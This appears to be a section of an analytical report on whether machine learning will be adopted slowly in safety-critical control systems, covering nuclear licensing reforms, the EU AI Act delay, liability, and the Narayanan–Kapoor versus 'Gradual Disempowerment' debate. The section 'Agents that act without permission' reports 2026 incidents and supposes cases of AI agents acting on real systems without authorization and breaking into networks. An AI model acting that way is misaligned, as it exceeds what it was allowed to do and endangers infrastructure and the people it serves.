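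Approving a plan for future updates could weaken oversight of a certified safety function, because the plan would replace a review of each version. But it could add tests for a fleet of home batteries, where none exist. If a grid operator made such a plan a condition of providing reserve, an aggregator that retrained its model every night would have to test every version before using it.

A plan would do least to speed up machine learning in the protection layer, because it removes repeated applications but not the need for evidence. To reach the 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 by testing alone, the vendor would have to run every new version on roughly 4,100 devices for a month before release, without letting it act, and the next version would be due by the end of that month.

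## Government efforts since 2024 to speed safety licensing

A change plan can shorten approval of later updates, but a product still has to pass its first review. Since 2024 governments have tried to shorten that review too, most actively for nuclear plants in the United States. Most of the measures concern siting, environmental effects or the length of hearings. Only a few affect the rules for a plant's control system, which a faster plant licence does not by itself relax.

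### The ADVANCE Act and the executive orders

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. The Act lowered licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. The NRC now says its mission includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". The Act speeds reactor licensing in general but sets no new technical requirements for control software.

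On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines for the revision as nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them.

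Executive Order 14301 directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal that each would reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. Trump's orders also let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorize reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

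### What the NRC finished by the deadline

*NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that NRC officials said in March 2026 they were on target to meet the deadline in Executive Order 14300. They missed it for most of the important rules. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), which uses the NRC's planned dates as of September, lists 28 rules under the order, 15 of them with final dates in 2027. NRC chairman Ho Nieh confirmed that month that the work would continue "well into next year", according to *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026).

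The White House caused some of the delay. Its regulatory office reviews most of these rules twice, before and after public comment, and the average review takes 70 days, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). At that average, two reviews take 140 days, about a quarter of the 18 months the president allowed.

The table covers the measures most relevant to reactors and their controls. Some began before the executive order.

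| Measure | What it speeds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, a framework for any reactor design | Reactor licensing | Final since March |
| More exemptions from environmental assessment | Environmental review of routine licence changes | In force since April |
| Generic environmental findings | Environmental review of new reactors | In force since May |
| Reuse of Energy Department and military test data | Reactor licensing | Final rule announced in October |
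| Time limits on contested hearings | New licences and licence amendments | Apply to cases announced from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the safety advisory committee | Licence renewals and amendments | Due in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
| Overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting | Siting and reactor licensing | Proposed, with a final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Newer standard for safety systems | Evidence for control systems | Proposed, with a final rule planned for October 2026 |
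| New guidance on digital upgrades | Approval of control systems | Draft issued in November |

The environmental measures save applicants from repeating the same analysis. For new reactors, the NRC studied 119 issues and reached general conclusions on 100 of them, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). A developer can cite a general conclusion if the project stays within its assumptions, such as noise below 65 decibels. The NRC also no longer needs an environmental assessment for some licence amendments on cybersecurity or quality assurance, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026). These measures don't reduce what an owner has to prove about the software.

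The rule limits hearings to 18, 12 or six months, depending on the complexity of the case, and licence amendments generally get 12 months. A hearing will start as soon as the NRC accepts that an objection warrants one, without waiting for the staff's technical review. The NRC's general counsel expects hearings to finish no later than that review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). If so, the technical review would determine how long a digital upgrade takes. A limit on hearings would not have removed the questions about Limerick that Constellation answered in its supplementary letters.

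The largest proposal is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described in Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The NRC published it in July, nearly five months after the deadline for proposals. The agency estimates it could save itself and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### The Energy Department's separate route

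The Department of Energy moved faster than the NRC. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which agreed to pay their own costs. Each company must sign a partnership agreement, agree with the department on how it will design for safety, submit a preliminary and then a final safety analysis, and pass a readiness review.

Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the programme, counts four new reactors that had reached criticality by 4 July 2026 and seven by late November. The first of the pilot reactors, built by Antares, reached criticality less than ten months after it was selected. It was at Idaho National Laboratory, so it arguably should not count towards a target for reactors outside the national laboratories. Two of the seven were experiments at a federal research centre in Nevada and were not part of the department's pilot programmes.

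These first runs tested the physics of the reactors but not their ability to produce power for months. Antares has already dismantled its reactor to make room for a successor. Radiant's one-megawatt reactor will be a harder test. In late October the department approved the Radiant reactor's final safety analysis, the first from the industry to cover full-power operation, and in November it was conducting the readiness review.

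This route changes who judges the evidence for the whole reactor, including its controls. The department both promotes and approves these reactors. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s partly to separate those two jobs.

A company selling a reactor design commercially usually still needs an NRC licence, but under the October rule it can reuse analysis and test data from Energy Department or military programmes. The NRC received nearly 140 distinct comments, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy, raised concerns that classified data could escape independent civilian review and that the other agencies accept different risks. In response, the NRC added a provision that its safety standards stay the same, and it says it will still review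 each design independently. Guidance on using the new route took effect on 23 November, the day of the deadline.

Test data can help a developer show how a reactor heats up and cools down, but it provides much less evidence about rare software failures. Radiant plans to test for the equivalent of 60 days at full power, or 1,440 hours. If a learned controller ran that long without a dangerous failure, its maker could claim with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 480 hours or so on average. Meeting the weakest safety integrity level (SIL) by testing alone would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

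### Changes to the rules for control systems

NRC regulations still refer to a 1991 standard for reactor safety systems. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which contains a new clause on common-cause failure. Only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address any common-cause failure that could weaken or defeat a safety function, would be binding. The NRC would treat the rest as guidance because the commissioners' 2023 policy already allows more methods than the clause lists.

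The rule would therefore put an existing demand into the regulations and let owners choose how to meet it. The NRC started this work before the executive orders and describes it as separate from them.

The draft guidance on digital upgrades could have a larger effect. Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted article *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft would remove wording that owners may have read as barring them from using 10 CFR 50.59 for digital upgrades to protection systems and to the systems that start emergency cooling. That rule covers changes made without NRC approval. The NRC said it wanted more owners to upgrade the systems that matter most for safety.

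An owner who qualified would skip the NRC's advance review, which would save far more time than a shorter hearing. But guidance cannot change the regulation, so the owner would still have to meet its limits on new or more likely malfunctions. That would be hard for a platform like Limerick's and harder for a neural network.

The owner would rate its own risk, as Boeing did with MCAS, and NRC inspectors could check that judgement only afterwards.

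### Staff and independence

The NRC is losing experienced people while it tries to work faster. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows, FedScoop reported. These losses could matter a good deal for software reviews, because a reviewer needs experience to notice a hazard that the applicant's tests do not cover.

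The deadlines add to the pressure, although the NRC can still take longer when it needs to. Nieh told Murphy that the agency would not approve anything unsafe in order to meet a deadline. The NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The same article describes new limits on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned the NRC about silent failures in digital systems. The NRC would no longer have to send licence renewals to the committee, and the regulations would no longer mention sending it licence amendments. An upgrade like Limerick's might therefore reach the committee only if the commissioners asked for a review. The committee would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

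The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The NRC expects it to save $16.1 million in total, less than 1 percent of the possible savings from the reactor licensing proposal. The stronger argument for the change is that the committee could spend more time on new designs.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September that the executive orders had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because the White House must now approve changes in regulation. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions. The president's power over the commissioners also affects the agency's independence. When Trump signed the orders, the White House said they would not remove any of the five commissioners. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

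The NRC has clearly lost some independence in writing rules. The evidence does not show that the White House has changed a technical finding about a particular reactor, but a commissioner who can be fired without cause has a reason to avoid unpopular decisions.

### Using AI to prepare applications

AI could make up for some of the lost staff, or it could add to the remaining reviewers' work. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that uses existing documents to assemble engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications. People then check the reports. The announcement included no measured savings or error rate.

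Both figures are needed to judge such a tool. Suppose an AI tool cuts the time engineers need to write a report from 2,000 hours to 200, but 50 of the report's 5,000 factual statements are wrong. If checkers find 90 percent of the mistakes, five remain. Those five would probably do no harm if they were all wrong dates, but even one wrong pressure limit could disable every channel of a protection system.

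Faster drafting also gives the regulator more to review. If applicants can prepare twice as many applications and the NRC has fewer reviewers, each application gets less attention or waits longer. AI tools for reviewers could relieve this, but they might miss the same mistakes as applicants' tools built on the same model.

### What supporters and critics can show

Supporters of faster licensing can cite how few nuclear plants were approved under the old system. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two since 1989, according to Broadband Breakfast. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs also discouraged new plants, so licensing does not explain the whole shortage. At the signing of the orders, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, blamed regulatory delay and complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

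Delay does harm even when the review is careful. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If its licence arrives a year late, other power stations must supply that electricity, often by burning gas. Delay also keeps old plants and their analog controls in service. The NRC's general findings on 100 environmental issues suggest that some of the earlier work had little value, because applicants had been repeating analyses that usually reached the same answer.

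Critics have good evidence that the public will see less information. The hearing rule ends the requirement for NRC staff to provide a hearing file and reduces what other participants must disclose, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC responded to some criticism by dropping two proposals. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue the merits of an objection before learning whether they could raise it.

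The NRC has also proposed removing the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). In February it dropped three planned security rules for spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because of Executive Order 14300. But one of those rules was proposed in 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), so it had made little progress even before the order.

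Some moves in 2026 ran against the push for faster licensing. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Department of Energy to disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorizes. Another bill would let the NRC pay certain staff more, which could help it keep experienced reviewers. House approval alone does not make either bill law.

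### Britain's nuclear review

Britain has had similar complaints about delay, but the changes proposed there are different. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, published 47 recommendations in November 2025. It wanted a single commission to coordinate the many bodies that approve nuclear projects, and regulators to stop demanding measures whose cost is far out of proportion to their benefit.

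Its best-known example was fish protection at the Hinkley Point C power station, which it said would cost about £700 million. One part of the system, an underwater sound deterrent, would save less than one salmon a year, along with several hundred other protected fish. Conservation groups disputed the estimates, which came from the developer's modelling.

The government accepted the recommendations in principle that month and promised to complete the reforms within two years. The reforms would mainly speed siting, environmental review and coordination between regulators. The demand that costs be proportionate to risk could eventually affect control systems too. During the British assessment of Hinkley Point C's design, the developers added a backup protection system that does not use computers. A future developer might argue that such a backup costs too much for the risk it removes, but the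 taskforce's proposals do not settle that argument.

### Europe's delay for high-risk AI

The EU has postponed rules for AI instead of speeding up an existing approval process. Under the AI Act as first passed, duties would have started in August 2026 for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The July 2026 amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

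This measure affects machine learning in control more directly than the others. It gives vendors another 16 months to produce the evidence the Act requires on data quality, accuracy and human oversight for AI safety components in utilities. Other rules still apply in the meantime, including IEC 61508 where a customer or regulator requires it.

The effect can last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a controller with a learned safety component in November 2027 could use it for 20 years without the Act's high-risk duties applying. If controllers last 20 years and utilities replace the same number each year, they would replace about 7 percent of them in 16 months.

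Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already in use, and this deadline may apply to some town waterworks. At privately owned utilities, each controller would stay exempt until the owner replaced or significantly changed it, so slow replacement would prolong the exemption.

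## The dispute over whether slow adoption will last

Governments can shorten a review or postpone a rule, but slow adoption also has causes that no single law controls. Two works from 2025 disagree about whether it will last. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push organizations into handing more and more decisions to AI. Neither work is mainly about control equipment, but both rest on premises that can be checked against the record of pumps, relays and reactors.

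### Why slowness might last

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and organizations rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the last step. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

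Regulation and the need for real-world experience also limit dangerous uses. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Each round of driving supplied data for the next, but safety limited how much larger the next round could be. If a company is willing to at most triple its mileage each year, going from 10,000 miles a year to 100 million takes more than eight years, however quickly its engineers improve the software.

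Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every condition that might arise.

One of their examples partly undercuts their case. The health software company Epic sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. The failure supports the claim that complex models are hard to validate. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers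 had put the tool into use since 2017, and that it did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration first. A flawed model therefore spread through organizations with strong safety duties without that review.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a better model does not make a refuelling outage happen sooner. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

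*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow, but argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about any S-shaped adoption curve. Someone who watched only the first decade of digital relays, for example, would have learned little about when most utilities would switch.

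### Why it might erode

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Applied to control equipment, the economic part of their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become better and faster than people at more decisions.
2. Organizations that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that delegate.
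3. The organizations that delegate gain money and influence, and use them to weaken the rules that hold them back.
4. Organizations stop training people for work they expect to automate, so returning to human control becomes harder.

The fourth step deserves more attention than it usually gets. If operators have not run a column by hand for ten years, the plant may have no usable manual mode, even if the switch still works. The owner would then have good reason to keep running a model whose reliability is in doubt.

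Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more reason the company has to get around it. Countries that keep strict limits may also lose ground to those that do not.

The second step depends on how large the savings from delegation are compared with profit margins. Suppose two chemical plants each have $100 million in sales and $95 million in costs. One adopts an optimizer that cuts its costs by 3 percent, or $2.85 million, and lowers its prices by the full saving. If the other has to match those prices, its profit falls from $5 million to $2.15 million, but it can stay in business. With a saving of 8 percent, the slower plant would lose $2.6 million a year and would have to adopt the optimizer or close.

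Competition pushes refineries, independent power producers, battery aggregators and equipment vendors to automate, but monopolies own much of the most critical equipment. No rival can take customers from a water utility or from most owners of transmission lines. These organizations face pressure indirectly, from vendors that put AI in standard products and from politicians who want to attract data centres.

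Another objection is that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). That assumption matters less here than in their predictions about whole societies, since learned controllers already choose setpoints in working buildings and plants, and their spread would continue even if AI research stopped.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the third step is that competition to cut corners on safety is an old problem, which regulation ended in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation by making companies bear the costs of their own accidents. In response, Kulveit and colleagues can cite the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence public opinion and the state. The 737 MAX supports both sides, because Congress tightened certification after the crashes but granted Boeing an exemption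 two years later.

Despite their contrasting titles, both camps expect more closed-loop control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every action, the person will usually approve actions without scrutiny or the system will lose out to "a less safe solution". They trust other forms of control instead, such as audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a limit. The camps disagree about whether organizations will keep paying for these controls once nobody is approving individual actions.

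### Liability and insurance

Companies have a reason to maintain those limits if they must pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had its licence revoked and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. Their sample of four companies, which includes Tesla, is small, and the decisive action against Cruise came from a regulator, not a court.

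They also explain why the pattern may fail elsewhere. When a car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the cause, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do. Control systems produce both kinds of harm. Investigators can trace an explosion to a valve, but they would have far more trouble showing that an optimizer had made shutdowns more frequent across 50 plants or worn out pumps a few years early.

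The law also makes utilities pay far more for wildfires than for blackouts, even when similar failures cause them. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims of about $30 billion for wildfires linked to its lines. New York courts found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent over the 1977 blackout, yet in 1985 the state's highest court denied compensation to a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs, because the landlord was the customer for that part of the building. A utility that fears lawsuits therefore has more reason to worry about a model that could start fires than about one that could cut off a city's power.

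Fear of lawsuits does not always slow automation, because claims sometimes arise from the older way of running equipment. Starting in 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric changed the settings on lines in fire-prone areas so that protective devices cut the power within about a tenth of a second of a fault. This caused more outages but reduced the risk of fire.

When a model only advises, the person who acts on the advice may be blamed. Scientific American describes a sepsis alert in a Nevada hospital that led a charge nurse to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart then noticed the patient's dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys might not cope with extra fluid. A nurse can be blamed for following such an alert or for ignoring it. If the same is true of control-room operators, the vendor has less to fear from a bad recommendation.

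Small companies also have too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds their assets. Suppose an aggregator with $30 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a blackout that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the aggregator can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $300,000. It would not pay $1 million a year for testing that removed the risk, even though the testing would save society an expected $20 million a year.

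Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer covering the full $2 billion would have to charge at least $20 million a year, and would lower the premium for a customer that tested properly. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, played a similar role by inspecting the boilers it insured. But insurers need past losses to set a price, and learned controllers have almost no record, so insurers may refuse the risk. Since January 2026, standard US policy wording has let them exclude claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. That exclusion would not clearly apply to a learned controller that sets pump pressures, but a similar one for control software would leave owners to carry the risk themselves. Large, cautious owners would probably wait, while a company with little to lose might go ahead.

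### Delays in series and routes in parallel

Both sides talk about how slow adoption is in general, but the speed depends on which route a model takes. When a route has several steps that must follow one another, their delays add up. When there are several routes, the earliest entry depends only on the fastest:

delay of a route = sum of the delays of its steps

earliest entry = smallest delay of any route

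As an invented example, suppose an owner must wait 20 years to replace a controller and then 5 more for the new one to be certified. The owner could instead take 1 year to install a software overlay that sends setpoints to the existing controller.

| Case | New certified controller | Software overlay | Earliest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 25 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Certification cut to 1 year | 21 years | 1 year | 1 year |
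| Certification doubled to 10 years | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3-year approval added to the overlay | 25 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Overlay banned | 25 years | None | 25 years |

Doubling the certification time or cutting it by 80 percent does not change when machine learning first enters. Adding a modest new approval to the fast route makes the wait four times as long. Defending certification alone would therefore do little to preserve the delay.

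The model's estimate for the slow route is too long. If the vendor certifies its product while the old controllers are still running, the two delays overlap and the route takes 20 years. Some owners also start with older equipment. If the controllers' ages are evenly spread, 5 percent come due for replacement every year, so the first certified learned controllers could enter service as soon as certification ends.

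It also treats the routes as substitutes, though they are only partly so. Suppose a plant has 100 automatic functions: 80 accept setpoints from other software, and 20 belong to the protection layer. After a year the overlay could influence all 80, while the other 20 would still have to wait for new equipment and an assessor. The slow route would then still protect the functions that matter most in an emergency, even though most of the plant already followed a model.

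Narayanan and Kapoor would question the figure of one year. In their September 2025 guide, they insist that making a capability available is different from people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. PJM's abandoned projects show similar problems in control rooms, where even a model that works well may have nobody to maintain it. These obstacles lengthen the fast route, but a vendor can remove them by offering to maintain the software itself, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

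### Whether AI shortens the slow steps

AI might also speed up the slow route by doing some of the engineering. Suppose the five years of certification consist of one year to write or convert the code, two to produce test evidence, one for the assessor's review and one for installation and site tests. If AI cut the first two parts by 80 percent, certification would take 2.6 years. The whole route would shrink by about a tenth, from 25 years to 22.6, because most of it is spent waiting for new hardware.

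Cheaper code could also shorten that wait. An old controller may run a program that nobody still at the plant wrote, and the cost and risk of converting it give the owner a reason to keep the controller. Owners already remove most relays before the relays fail. If conversion became cheap and reliable, an owner might replace controllers after 12 years instead of 20, which would save more time than all the faster paperwork.

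In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, a claim that has little to do with safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Google had also not checked whether the agents copied existing code, although simple operating systems are common student projects. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for long periods without getting stuck.

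Even if the claim is correct, it concerns writing code, which was seldom the expensive part of safety-critical software. seL4, a small operating system core completed in 2009, took about two person-years to design and write and about 20 to prove that the code met its specification. A control system that cost $900 to write would still need that kind of verification.

AI could help most by finding mathematical proofs, because a small conventional program can check a finished proof and the assessor doesn't have to trust the AI that found it. If AI writes a test report, somebody has to repeat the tests or trust the report. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use formal verification to check AI-generated code.

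Proofs about neural networks remain narrower. Later programs can handle much larger networks than the collision-avoidance ones that Reluplex checked, but they usually prove simple properties, such as that a small change to an image does not change its label. For the next few years, proving that the conventional limits around a network always work will probably be more useful. That would make overlays safer and easier to defend, which might speed up their adoption, already the fastest route to automation.

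The Idaho system for drafting nuclear licence applications is the closest to safety-critical work of the AI tools described here, and its developers announced no measured savings. The evidence that AI shortens certification is therefore still weak. It would be much stronger if an assessor accepted AI-produced proofs for a SIL 3 function, or if a plant converted its old control code with AI and then published the faults it found.

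### Agents that act without permission

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorization. Such incidents could lead to tighter rules, which would strengthen the case that slow adoption will last. Regulators have tightened rules after accidents before, introducing new circuit breakers after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

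How quickly rules follow depends largely on whether a regulator already has the power to act. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the 737 MAX because it had approved the plane, but Congress took 40 years after the 1965 blackout to make grid reliability standards mandatory. No agency licenses the models that choose setpoints, so regulators would often need a new law before they could restrict them.

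New rules might also not cover these models. A rule written in response to rogue agents would probably limit what agents can reach, for example by keeping them off networks that connect to control equipment. A model that only chooses cooling settings cannot seek out other systems to enter, so its owner would have a good argument that the rule was not meant for it. Boards and insurers may distinguish less carefully between the two. After reports of agents breaking into computers, a utility might postpone every AI project for a year, including the harmless ones.

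The argument from slow adoption also doesn't cover unauthorized agents. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt the technology. An agent that nobody has told to attack can do the same. If it can reach a pumping station's control network, it can cause harm even if the utility plans to keep its controllers until 2045 and has never bought any machine learning.

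### When slowness is the danger

Old equipment may make such an intrusion easier, because many old devices no longer receive security updates. Kapoor and Narayanan list power grids among the systems that are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. Old equipment also causes harm without an attacker. In their September 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

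An invented example shows how long it might be worth waiting to replace a controller. Suppose an old controller has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious failure from wear or attack, while a new learned controller has a 3 percent chance in its first year on the market. The new controller's chance halves every year as users report faults and the vendor fixes them. The table gives the expected number of failures at 100 sites over ten years.

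| When the owner switches | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.0 |
| After 2 years | 3.5 |
| After 5 years | 5.2 |
| Not within the 10 years | 10.0 |

Waiting two years is better than rushing, but waiting ten is worse, because the benefit of delay comes early while the cost of keeping the old equipment continues every year. With these figures, a 20-year wait would be a poor safeguard even if it were guaranteed to last.

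The result also depends on another owner adopting first. If all owners wait, nobody reports faults, and the learned controller is as dangerous in year five as in year one. Fault reports are the feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor say safety-critical uses need, and slow adoption can produce too few of them. Each owner would prefer to adopt third or fourth, as happened with digital protection systems at US reactors.

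Someone who defends slow adoption can reply that the example leaves out the obvious alternative, a new conventional controller. If its chance of serious failure were 0.2 percent a year, 100 sites would have an average of two failures in ten years, fewer than in any row of the table. In that case, the danger of old equipment would be a reason to replace it sooner, but not necessarily with machine learning.

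This reply is strong for a function that conventional control performs well, but the same obstacles delay both kinds of replacement. A conventional controller with better security also needs money, an outage and sometimes an assessor, and paying owners to retire old devices early would speed adoption of whatever vendors are selling by then. Some protection can be added before equipment is replaced. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay experts to attack grids and other weakly defended systems, with AI where it helps, and report what they find. A utility could then put a firewall in front of a 25-year-old controller this year and decide later what should replace it.
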